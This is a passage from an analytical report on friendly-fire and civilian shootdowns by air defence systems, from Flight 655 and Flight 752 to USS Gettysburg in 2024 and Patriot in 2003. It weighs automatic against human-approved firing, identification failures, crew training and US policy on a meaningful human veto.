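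The headquarters' agreement added little, because it relied on Vincennes's description of the target, much as the command centre in 2003 relied on its batteries' tracks. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was in a better position to correct the mistake. He had judged the aircraft to be no threat, but he did not challenge Vincennes in time.

If Aegis had been firing automatically, it probably would have spared the airliner under a rule that covered only fast, descending aircraft, because the radar data were right. Under a rule to engage any track marked hostile, Aegis could have destroyed the airliner sooner, because it would have acted on the sailors' mistaken identification without waiting for Rogers.

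### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, January 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defence crews then waited for retaliation. Iran did not close its airspace to airliners. A few hours later a Revolutionary Guard crew near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just left the city's main airport for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board.

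The crew was operating a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. According to Iran's accident investigators, soldiers had not realigned the vehicle properly after moving it, so its display showed every direction about 105 degrees too far clockwise. The airliner was flying north-west, on a heading of about 310 degrees, but the display showed it flying north-east, on a heading of about 55 degrees, apparently towards Tehran, and the operator took it for a cruise missile.

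The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the command centre. Procedure required him not to fire without approval, but he fired anyway. He launched a second missile about half a minute later, when the radar still showed a target.

General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, then commander of the Guard's aerospace force, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. According to the accident investigators' timeline, about 45 seconds passed between detection and the first launch. Both figures could be right if the ten seconds began when the operator decided the target was hostile. But the longer interval is the better guide to what the crew could have checked. Turning a radar the wrong way does not change the height it measures, so the target should still have appeared to be climbing, which would be odd for a cruise missile about to strike.

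Much of this account rests on evidence that Iran controlled. A Canadian government team that reviewed the case in 2021 found no sign that Iran had planned to destroy the airliner. The team thought Iran's explanation was incomplete, however, and blamed senior officials for leaving the airspace open.

Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the Tor crew was cut off from people who knew what was flying. The Patriot crew's rules let it fire in self-defence, while the Tor operator broke a rule that required someone else's consent. When communications fail, such a rule can protect aircraft only if crews are willing to let a possible missile through. A computer lock on the launcher would enforce the rule more reliably, but an enemy could then stop the launcher from firing by jamming its radio.

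According to an Australian Army article published by The Cove, the Aegis and Tor-M1 crews that shot down civilian aircraft had set the wrong level of automation because of mistaken judgements about whether they were in open conflict or something short of it. That judgement also determines how much traffic people expect to be civilian. But a different setting would not have corrected a misaligned radar or a false report of a descent, and a person chose to fire in both cases.

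### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air and missile defence of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts. It was the first ship to deploy from a programme to extend the lives of ageing cruisers and had been in the Red Sea for less than a week, American Homefront Project (2025) reported. Just before midnight Greenwich time on 21 December 2024, early on 22 December locally, it fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets preparing to land on Truman. One missile destroyed the first jet after its crew had ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second jet.

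The Navy published a redacted investigation a year later. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a superior or colleague is making a mistake.

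The cruiser Gettysburg had operated with the carrier Truman's group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Navy had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days for lack of a refuelling ship. On the night of the incident, Truman launched the group's first strikes on the Houthis. Gettysburg had not helped to plan them, and members of its watch team did not know when the jets would leave or how they would return.

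Responsibility for the airspace was split as well. Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, explains in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that an officer on Truman controlled the defending fighters while Gettysburg controlled missile defence. The cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing, but these omitted the fighters' defensive plan and the ranges at which fighters should hand targets over to ships. In 2003, one headquarters coordinated the aircraft and another commanded the Patriots, with much the same result.

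#### Faults that the new watch did not know about

Several sensors and links failed or worked badly that night. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down on Gettysburg from about 18:15 until just after 21:00 Greenwich time. Shukla reports that the ship's IFF equipment had averaged 11 faults a day in the previous week. It failed five more times in the last five hours, and the crew reset it without reporting the failures up the chain of command.

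TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the IFF display could show old data, leave out encrypted replies or fail to match a reply to its track. The crew had also reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so a helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's airborne warning aircraft was faulty.

According to The Washington Times (2025), the sailors who then took over the watch in the combat information center did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, and the returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

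The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the IFF and radar faults. The statement may mean only that no weapon malfunctioned. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident.

A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much the handover could have mattered. Suppose the crew expects one missile for every ten friendly aircraft. If IFF identifies 99 per cent of friendly aircraft, a missile is 100 times more likely than a friendly aircraft to give no reply, so a missing reply raises the probability of a missile from about 9 to 91 per cent. If faults hide half of the friendly replies, a missing reply raises it only to about 17 per cent. A sailor who believed the equipment was working could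 therefore have been very confident that a track was a missile when the missing reply was only weak evidence.

The Tornado's transponder had probably failed without its crew knowing. On Gettysburg, the important faults were on the shooter's side, and the earlier watch had discovered them and could have warned the next watch.

#### From detection to the second missile

In Shukla's account, Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks at 23:23 Greenwich time. Three people took part in the decision to fire: the captain, the tactical action officer and the officer in charge of anti-aircraft warfare. At 23:24 the ship announced by radio that it was engaging a track with missiles, and fired the first missile in self-defence. It fired at the second jet about 40 seconds later. Marine Corps Times puts both launches about a minute later than Shukla does, at 23:25 and 23:26.

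The tracks should have looked strange for cruise missiles. The first jet was at 2,000 feet (about 610 metres) and 300 knots (154 metres per second). The second was five nautical miles behind at 5,000 feet (about 1,520 metres). The hypothetical Aegis rule in the earlier example covered targets below 300 metres and faster than 250 metres per second. It would not have fired at either jet, because both were too high and the first was also too slow. The version widened to catch slow drones would still have excluded both on height. Real missiles and rules vary, and the radar's measurements may have been poor that night, but a well-written automatic rule might have done better here than three experienced people.

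The Gettysburg investigators found that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They acknowledged that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Fogarty's investigation had found that Rogers acted prudently, given what his crew told him and how little time he had. The two investigations seem to have applied different standards, with Fogarty's concentrating on the information that had reached the captain and the Gettysburg investigation giving more weight to what the captain could have learned, including the condition of his own equipment.

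#### Whether anyone objected

Apparently nobody objected firmly enough to stop the first launch. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs or not voicing concerns. The investigators also found that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which is automation bias even though the system did not fire automatically.

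Earlier in the evening, the Houthis had responded to the strikes sooner than expected, and commanders had reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. This surprised Captain Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to say he was concerned. He therefore knew that the plan for the aircraft had changed, but he still believed that all of them had landed.

At 23:25, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed symbols for friendly aircraft on what the group had identified as a missile. Somebody then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times reports that the battle watch captain, the officer running the staff's watch, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that others ignored or did not hear calls for a ceasefire. Both reports can be true if the calls came from people without command of the ship, or went out on circuits that the relevant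 officers were not listening to.

The carrier had a small chance to help the second jet. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports the finding that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the shot at it. The launches were only about 40 seconds apart, which would have left the cruiser no time to react if the admiral's staff needed 10 seconds to understand the announcement, 20 to check where the jets were and 10 to give an order. But the first jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, so people on Truman knew an aircraft was in the landing pattern. A staff that had kept track of the jets would not have needed the 20 seconds.

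The second crew saved themselves by lighting their afterburners when they saw the first missile explode and another turn towards them. They also prepared to eject. The second missile's motor burned out about five seconds before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Gettysburg had launched that missile with a helicopter close by. The first launch had overwhelmed the helicopter pilots' night-vision goggles, and nobody had told them that the ship was about to fire.

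Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft as a target but did not fire at it. If a person's doubt stopped that engagement, the veto came too late to save the jet that had already been shot down.

The Navy says it disciplined those involved or otherwise held them accountable, but it has not named them or published the penalties. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. According to Marine Corps Times, some of the aircrew shared their accounts with colleagues because they thought nobody was preventing a repeat, and a third party posted the accounts online.

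### Kuwait, March 2026, and a new term

At the start of March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters, killing nobody. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* reports that one of the pilots had to eject again about a month later, when an Iranian missile hit his aircraft.

Reports differ on whether a Patriot battery or a fighter shot down the three F-15Es. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published within days of the incident, reported that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, while The Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. Two later reports do not settle the question. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (Valduga, 2026) reported that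 data compiled by the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire. In December, the Associated Press's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti "air defenses", which suggests a ground battery but could loosely include a fighter on air defence duty.

New Lines Magazine asks whether all three jets failed to answer an IFF query. If each transponder had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Whether a Patriot or a fighter fired, a shared cause is much more likely, such as a fault in the shooter's equipment, wrong codes or someone not querying the jets. It is too early to use the incident as a warning about automated weapons, as the magazine does. A person probably chose each target if a pilot fired, but if a Patriot fired,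 that would depend on its mode, which no official finding has established.

Later in the same war, on 4 December 2026, another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Two days later the Pentagon said it would replace "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", defined as the engagement of American or allied forces by friendly units. The new term would cover both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but not the airliners. It also does not distinguish between targets chosen by a person and those chosen by a computer.

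### The cases side by side

The times below measure slightly different things, so they indicate only roughly how long people had.

| Case | Mode or decision | Time available | Information missing | Who could have stopped the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Crew apparently fired | About 1 minute; Hawley says under 10 seconds | IFF reply, wider air picture | The crew, by waiting |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic, after an order to ready launchers | Seconds after the order | A different type of sensor; awareness of the mode | The tactical director, before the order |
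| Flight 655, 1988 | Captain decided | 3 minutes 40 seconds | The correct height trend and IFF mode | The captain or his officers; perhaps USS Sides |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Operator decided | 10 seconds claimed; about 45 in the timeline | True direction; contact with command | The operator, by waiting for approval |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain decided | 1 to 2 minutes; about 40 seconds more for the second jet | Reliable IFF; the jets' return plan | The captain or watch team; the admiral for the second shot |
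| F-15Es, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Probably a shared identification failure | Not established |

More time did not reliably lead to better decisions. Rogers had the most time of any of them, and his shot killed the most people. More time can help when someone uses it to get evidence that does not depend on the original mistake, such as the Tornado's change of flight path as it came in to land. On Vincennes, the extra minutes mostly brought Rogers more reports from sailors who already believed they were watching an F-14.

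Flights 655 and 752 both left late, the Ukrainian one by almost an hour. A crew that relied on a timetable could therefore have become more suspicious of a harmless aircraft. Live information from air traffic controllers would have been much better, but a crew in combat needs a way to get it within a minute.

### Would required approval have saved White?

The best argument for allowing only a person to fire is that it would have prevented a launch that the tactical director apparently did not intend. Echo's operators would then have had a chance to check the track before deciding whether to fire.

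Judging by the other cases, this probably would not have been enough. Rogers and the captain of Gettysburg had less agreement between separate radars than Echo's crew did, and they still fired. Requiring approval gives people a chance to refuse, but crews who think they are under attack may treat approval as one more step in defending themselves.

Alpha Battery's reported refusal to fire that night is evidence that a human veto can help, although its officers had more time than Echo's and less reason to fear for their own lives. Requiring approval would probably have improved White's chance of survival, though perhaps only slightly.

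A list of mistaken shootdowns is also a biased sample of human judgement, because it leaves out most of the times when people held fire. The captain of Sides, the crew of USS Coontz in 1987 and Echo's officers on the day after White's death all decided against firing. Even if crews refuse nine out of ten mistaken engagements, investigators will mainly study the tenth. These cases therefore show that human approval can fail, but not how often it does.

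Requiring approval from a headquarters with a better air picture might have helped in the Tornado case, if the battery had been able to reach one.

### What recurs without automatic fire

People were expecting an attack in all of these cases except Kuwait and the F-16, where too little is known to say. Vincennes was already fighting gunboats, Iran had just fired on American troops, and Gettysburg's group had spent hours defending itself against drones and missiles. The Patriot crews of 2003 were watching for Iraqi missiles. Expecting an attack is reasonable in war, but it means people need less evidence before they treat an ambiguous track as hostile. Training and better displays can reduce this problem, but taking the computer out of the firing decision does not remove it.

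Identification was also missing or misleading in each case, for different reasons. The Tornado's transponder probably failed, a Vincennes sailor attributed another aircraft's reply to the airliner, and Gettysburg's own equipment was unreliable. Each crew treated the output as evidence about the target, although it partly reflected the state of a device. People who fire by hand need to know the condition of their sensors as much as people who supervise automatic fire do.

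People nearby often had information that could have stopped the shot. Sides's captain thought the Iranian aircraft was harmless, Truman's controllers were talking to a jet that Gettysburg was about to attack, and Gettysburg's previous watch knew about the IFF faults. In the Tornado and Flight 752 cases, the main obstacle was a broken or inadequate communications link. People on Gettysburg could communicate, but they spoke up too late or too quietly.

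An unintended launch can happen only when a system fires automatically. In Hawley's account, the Patriot director did not mean to shoot. Rogers, the Tor operator and Gettysburg's captain all did, though they were mistaken about the target.

The cases also differ in what happens when nobody acts. If Rogers or the Tor operator had done nothing, the airliner would have flown on, whereas Echo's interceptors launched without anyone at the battery deciding to fire. Even when a person makes the decision, inaction by others can let a shot go ahead. Gettysburg's group used command by negation, so after the captain announced the engagement, silence from his officers and the admiral let it continue. A rule that one person must approve each shot would not have changed that. Requiring a second officer to agree would have, but it would also have delayed firing by a few seconds when the target was a real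 missile.

Misclassification by software falls between the two groups. It can lead to a shot in either mode, but a flaw in shared software can cause the same error at several batteries at once, as may have happened at Echo and Alpha. The sailors' error about Flight 655 misled one ship's crew and the headquarters that relied on them, while the crew of the Sides made their own assessment and reached the right answer.

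## Warnings before 2003 and what changed afterwards

Years before the shootdowns over Kuwait and Iraq, the US Army had evidence that Patriot could misclassify the objects it tracked. Some doubts about automatic mode predate the system's entry into service. Hawley took part in development studies from the late 1970s until January 1984, and by his account they supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. After the 1991 Gulf War he heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, which he attributes to faulty classification and identification in automatic mode. Patriot hit no friendly aircraft in that war, however, and the Army took this as proof that automatic mode worked.

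In 1992 Hawley reviewed the research on people and automation for a project at Fort Bliss and concluded that the Army was heading for trouble. He urged system and training developers to be cautious, without success, and set out his case in an early, unpublished version of *The Human Side of Automation*. After the shootdowns he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A senior warrant officer on the inquiry team later told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley's memory is the only evidence for that remark. The version he published with two colleagues in 2005 is not evidence of how specific the original was, because they wrote it after the shootdowns.

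A research note that the Army printed in June 1994 is firmer evidence. Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, warned that badly designed automation could make operators lose track of events and lose basic skills. Operators who no longer did the work themselves might be slow to notice an abnormal situation and decide how to respond. These problems would often appear at critical moments. This is close to the "one minute of panic" that General Vane described ten years later. But the warning was general, and a crew could not have learned from it that a descending jet can look like a missile.

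According to Hawley, a series of operational tests showed that Patriot's automated logic misclassified tracks. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon test director, told Government Executive that joint tests in the early 1990s had found communications problems when air defence systems were used to tell friend from foe. In a 1995 report, he traced part of the trouble to the services' different message formats, terms and methods of matching tracks. In a 2003 briefing, the Army acknowledged that too few aircraft had been positively identified during exercises in the region, partly because too many IFF queries had overloaded the aircraft's transponders.

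These warnings predicted much of what went wrong in 2003, but not when it would happen or how often. Hawley thinks his field is very good at predicting the kinds of error people make with automation, but very weak at predicting their number and timing. A commander who did not know how many mistakes to expect could easily choose a mode that had apparently just beaten Iraq's Scud missiles.

### Why the warnings did not reach the crews

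Almost nobody read the 1994 note. According to a notice inside it, the Army sent it only to the defence document archive, where people had to know to look for it. A commander who found it would have learned little he or she could use immediately, because Hawley mainly proposed a simulator for studying the problem. He admitted that nobody knew how to keep operators meaningfully involved without losing some of the benefits of automation.

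The test results were more useful, but the Army regarded them mainly as a matter for software developers. Bode and Watts, drawing on later work by Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares, report that the Army repeatedly promised a technical fix "just around the corner". If a fix was coming, there was little reason to rewrite the training. But the software upgrades never fully solved the misclassification problem, and the crews went to war without having heard of it.

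The Army's test procedures made this outcome more likely. Evaluators treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of how well the weapon worked. When operators made mistakes in a test, officials tended to call them isolated training problems to be corrected later. According to Hawley, most never were. A programme manager had to produce a plan for correcting faults in the equipment before the Army released it to units, and an independent evaluator checked progress. If the fault lay in training, the evaluator could inform the commands responsible but not require them to answer.

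Specialists in Hawley's own field, human factors, also missed the problem. He reviewed 20 years of their Patriot assessments and found that they had concentrated on controls, displays and questionnaires. Their documents did not mention USS Vincennes, although its crew had faced a similar task. Questionnaires were a poor way to find hidden weaknesses because operators could not report faults they did not know about. Hawley's criticism is more credible because much of it is directed at his colleagues, though it also makes his own early warning look better.

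Meanwhile, the Army moved in the opposite direction. After 1991 it put less experienced people in its Patriot crews and gave them less training.

### What became of the recommendations

The inquiries and reviews after the shootdowns led to recommendations about the aircraft, the batteries and the links between them:

| Recommendation | Known outcome |
|---|---|
| Repair Mode 4 IFF | US forces moved to Mode 5, but identification still fails |
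| Check IFF after take-off and warn aircrew of every failure | Britain was making both changes in May 2004 |
| Share one air picture | New radio links from 2004; IBCS still in testing in 2025 |
| Give operators more control | More oversight of firing decisions; automatic mode still mostly all or nothing in 2017 |
| Train on confusing scenarios | Army added incidents like those of 2003; courses not much longer by 2017 |

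The Defense Science Board was puzzled that Mode 4's known weakness had never attracted enough support for a proper repair. In February 2004 it heard a briefing on Mode 5, the encrypted mode that has since replaced Mode 4. A transponder without power cannot reply, however good its encryption, and the shooter's equipment can also fail, as it did aboard USS Gettysburg in 2024. Abraham, in *Iran war*, counts four US fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in the war with Iran. Telling friends from enemies is still difficult, whatever part IFF played in those losses.

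The British changes were meant to catch undetected transponder faults. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, which would find a fault already present at take-off, as the one in ZG710 may have been. He also wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every way the IFF could fail, so that it would alert the crew to a fault that developed later. The Ministry of Defence wrote in May 2004 that this work was under way.

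Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the transponder fails on one in a hundred of 41,000 flights. Half of these 410 faults are present at take-off and half develop later. If the check finds 90 per cent of the early faults, and the warning reveals 90 per cent of the remaining faults, about 23 crews will fly without knowing that their transponder has failed. That is far fewer than 410, but still more than twice the nine missiles that Patriot engaged in 2003. Crews who know about the fault can follow the procedure for a failed IFF, provided that their instructions are clearer than the ones the RAF board criticised.

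The Defense Science Board also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft, although keeping to the published speeds and heights had not protected Main.

Progress on a shared air picture was slow. The board expected Patriot to merge into a better-connected system, the Medium Extended Air Defense System, by about 2015. In 2026 the Army was still using Patriot in combat and hoped IBCS would provide the common picture. Twenty-two years after an isolated battery shot down the Tornado, IBCS had reached testing with operational users, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

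It is less clear how much control the Army meant to return to operators. Government Executive reported that the 2003 briefing advised crews to run Patriot manually rather than automatically. That would have been the most far-reaching reform, but the reporter may have misunderstood the briefing. The sentence the article quotes urges commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units". The RAF board used "autonomous" for a battery cut off from its headquarters, and the Army may have meant the same.

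According to Hawley, the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. The Army increased oversight of engagement decisions, and instructors began teaching trainees how to question the system's classification of a track. But in 2017 he still described automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. The Army seems to have changed what it taught operators more than it changed their controls.

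It also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training. The Defense Science Board had asked for confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", which is a harder requirement to meet. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) point out in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that a surprise soon becomes another drill once it is part of the syllabus. A crew that has practised on a Tornado descending towards Ali Al Salem will recognise that case, but may not notice when the software mistakes a helicopter for a cruise missile.

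They wanted the Army to tell crews how reliable the software was in different situations and why it failed. The research they cite suggests that people can manage imperfect automation if they know in advance what kinds of mistakes it makes, but that automation less than about 75 per cent reliable is worse than none. Patriot's reliability in 2003 depends heavily on the measure. If Riggs's sources are right, only a third of the supposed missiles were real, but the 18 known false ones came from about 41,000 friendly flights. An instructor who quoted only the second figure, though accurate, would mislead crews about how far to trust a missile symbol.

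### The Air Force takes over the decision to fire

The strictest reform came after White's death, when the Air Force began requiring its specific permission for every Patriot shot. It could do this because it had operational control of the Patriot units. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

This rule would probably have saved the Tornado, because the isolated battery was unlikely to get an answer from the Air Force within a minute. It might also have saved White, because Air Force controllers were more likely than a Patriot battalion to know where friendly aircraft were.

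Against a fast missile, the cost could be high. The table combines the approximate 90 seconds that batteries had to detect and engage a FROG-7 with Bertuccelli's estimates for the Al Samoud and for each step of an engagement:

| | FROG-7 | Al Samoud |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 90 s | 180–240 s |
| Detection and launcher preparation | 40 s | 40 s |
| Crew's own check | 10–60 s | 10–60 s |
| Left for permission and the interceptor's flight | 40 s at most | 80–190 s |

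A Patriot crew would have time for a 30-second call to the Air Force against an Al Samoud. Against a FROG-7, the call would leave 10 seconds for the interceptor after the quickest possible check, and a slow check would leave no time for the call. Hawley wrote that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", though the rest of the war never tested this.

This rule depended on a working radio, as did the approval rule that the Tor operator broke near Tehran. Before imposing it, commanders need reliable links and controllers who can answer quickly. Otherwise, they have to delegate authority as soon as an attack seems likely.

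### The battalion command post and the 2006 test

Another proposal was to move the decision from the battery's shelter to the Patriot battalion's headquarters. The Army planned a Fire Coordination Center there, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis ship. If it worked, its staff would decide when to fire. Hawley took the plan as an acknowledgement that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone.

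The idea addressed a real weakness. But to do better than the command centre did on 2 April 2003, the new centre would have needed a larger staff, information from other kinds of sensor, and the ability to act quickly. Any battery that lost contact with it would again have depended on the two people in its van.

The Army tried out the centre in 2006, in an operational test of Post-Deployment Build 6, a software revision meant to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Instructors held the planned sessions, but individuals and crews did not reach the required standard. They had too little practice in fighting an air battle, inadequate standards and poor feedback.

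In the test, crews again shot at friendly aircraft, and some of the same human errors reappeared. The system dropped tracks, matched them wrongly and lost network connections. Hawley called the fratricides and the conditions that lead to them "all-too-frequent". He gave no count, so readers can't tell from his account whether the error rate was higher or lower than in 2003.

The poor training also makes the result hard to interpret. If a crew fires on a friendly aircraft, the new software may have misled the crew, or a better crew might have caught the mistake. Testing the same software with a second, properly trained group could have separated these explanations. Instead, planners rewrote parts of the test to suit what the crews could do. Hawley borrows the GAO's term "hollow test" for a test that takes place on schedule but provides little information about the system.

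Still, the test showed that crews with ordinary training, to whom the Army was going to give the software, could not use it safely. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. Yet according to Hawley, his team came under "enormous pressure" to support the software's conditional release. The request for release mostly ignored the human errors, on the promise of later fixes.

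Much as before 2003, the evaluators had found a training problem but could not order the training commands to solve it. Hawley reports some progress at the air defence school and a trial of new training methods in one battalion, which he calls a tentative first step.

### Training and staffing since then

Hawley and colleagues compared how long different organisations prepared people before giving them full responsibility:

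| Job | Preparation |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller on long-distance routes | 28–40 months |

For Americans, practice in a unit could be as short as four months. The enlisted course lasted 19 weeks, but more than half of it covered maintenance, so a new assistant spent less than ten weeks of the course learning to fight an air battle. According to research that the three cite, becoming an entry-level expert in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work.

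Israeli training took longer and was harder to pass. Future officers first served as enlisted operators, then spent a year in a unit before their final course. After that, they worked in crews of three officers, and anyone who failed a periodic examination could no longer stand alert. The table does not show that Israeli Patriot crews made fewer mistakes. Controllers guide aircraft every day, while a Patriot crew may rarely fire, so the same number of months may give them very different experience. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that either organisation had found the right length of training.

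By 2017 the Army had not substantially increased training time. Hawley wrote that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient at air battle work, and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. Turnover may matter as much as course length. If an operator needs two years to become an expert and leaves after two and a half, the Army gets only six months of expert work.

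The workload has also made training difficult. Shephard Media's *Patriot maintenance delays hindering US Army training* describes an earlier report in which the GAO urged the Army to review its maintenance schedules so that soldiers could train more. At the time, more than half of the Patriot force was deployed, stationed abroad or preparing to deploy.

The Army calls Patriot its "most stressed force element" and plans four more battalions, according to TWZ's *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*. The new battalions could eventually give crews more time at home to train, but at first they could make inexperience worse. If the Army spreads the same number of expert operators over a quarter more battalions, each will have 20 per cent fewer of them. Defense Daily's *Army Plans To Create More Patriot Units, But Faces Recruitment Challenges* reported that recruitment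 problems had already limited an earlier expansion.

Combat has since given some crews far more practice than their predecessors had. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* reported in 2026 that the command responsible for air defence in the Middle East had brought down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months. That total probably includes some brought down by units with other weapons, but it is still a much higher rate than 11 Patriot engagements in a month. Whether the experience lasts depends on how long these soldiers stay in their jobs. The reports on the strained force do not give current figures for that or for course lengths.

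Noel Del Real, the command's senior warrant officer, told Aviation Week that soldiers who accept that they are the enemy's main target go into a "high-vigilance, high-focus mode". That partly answers Vane's question about how to establish vigilance. But it also carries a risk for friendly pilots, because crews that expect an attack can be quicker to conclude that they are under attack.

Air defenders are working with Raytheon on cables up to three times as long, so that a hit on one part of a battery may spare the soldiers and equipment elsewhere in it. If this applies to the 38-metre cable between radar and control station in the 1987 manual, the distance could grow to about 114 metres. The change could also protect friendly pilots, because a crew less threatened by anti-radiation missiles can more safely wait a few seconds before firing at what may be a friendly aircraft.

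### Three readings of the record

The Army's actions after 2003 suggest that it saw the shootdowns as the result of separate, correctable faults. It revised the software, improved the radios, added oversight and changed some of the training. This approach had considerable merit, because a working data link, narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile, or a check of the target's speed might have prevented a death without any new theory of human control.

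The recent fighting also offers some support, since no American Patriot battery is known to have hit any of the four fighters that Abraham counts. But this could be due to restrictions on the batteries as much as to better equipment or crews. A fair comparison with 2003 would also require knowing how many friendly flights passed within the batteries' range.

The 2006 test is the best evidence against the Army's view, because crews still fired on friendly aircraft after the Army had corrected many known faults. Each correction fixes an error that somebody has already noticed, so crews still have to cope with new ones. Even known problems can survive several rounds of repairs if nobody is required to correct faults in training.

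Hawley calls his alternative prudent use. He accepts automatic fire, especially against mass missile attacks, on three conditions. Crews must know that the system is fallible and learn by experience when to trust it. They must also build expertise by working through difficult cases. And developers must test the division of work between people and machine before the final test, while they can still change it. In 2025 the GAO criticised the Army for failing to adopt modern design tools across its air defence projects, which suggests that development habits were still a problem.

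He largely admits the weakness in his position. He writes that people are very poor at supervising automation, calls reliable supervision of a complex system an "unreasonable performance expectation", and is no longer sure what adequate training would mean. If he is right, prudent use depends on crews doing something that even good crews cannot do reliably. Bode and Watts similarly regard stringent training as necessary but "not a panacea", because a skilled operator may still have too little time or information. The captain of Gettysburg had far more experience than the lieutenant who fired on the Tornado, but his ship also shot down a friendly jet.

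Hawley could reply that prudent use lowers the risk without eliminating it. He expects some accidents in any system of this kind. That is a reasonable defence, but the Army must then also decide how many mistakes it will accept and when it should not use automatic fire at all.

Bode and Watts studied 28 air defence systems and looked closely at four that had been involved in mistaken shootdowns. They conclude that people often keep the formal power to decide but have lost the time, knowledge and information they need to use it meaningfully. As militaries gradually added automation, they came to regard this reduced role as normal. Operators are then "set up to fail" and may take the blame for a design they could not control.

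Unlike the Army's view, this explains how an inquiry can find that everybody followed the rules, as Central Command did in the Tornado case, even when the rules set too low a standard for human control. It also explains how an evaluation centre could find that crews were not ready for a system without anyone stopping its release.

Bode and Watts want their conditions for meaningful control to become firm limits in international law. Applied strictly, these would rule out automatic fire at a ballistic missile whenever the operator had no time to examine the target, which would endanger the people under the missile. A treaty could make an exception for such attacks, but it would also cover the mode that Echo Battery was in when it killed White.

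The Patriot case also provides a counterexample to Bode and Watts's claim about what militaries regard as normal. The Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire for years, at some risk to the troops they defended. Bode and Watts count this sort of response as a tactical change rather than a rethinking of automation, and they are right that the Army went on using automatic mode. But the Air Force did not simply accept mistaken shots as normal, since it gave up so much missile defence to prevent them.

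### Whether US policy requires a usable veto

A US law of 1987 requires an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defences fire. The wording that Hawley quotes concerns strategic defences against missiles in the boost or post-boost phase, early in flight. Patriot attacks shorter-range missiles near the end of their flight, so the law, read literally, does not seem to cover it. Hawley nevertheless treats the law as applying to Patriot, as do Bode and Watts.

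Hawley also mentions a Pentagon requirement for "positive human control", but says nobody has clearly defined it. In his experience, officials have been satisfied with little more than a "warm body" at the console.

The 2012 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and stop engagements before unacceptable damage occurs. This requires a veto, and arguably a usable one, since a veto that always came too late would not fit the definition. But the definition does not set a minimum time for operators to act. It could also cover a system that a person stops only after it has mistakenly fired on one aircraft.

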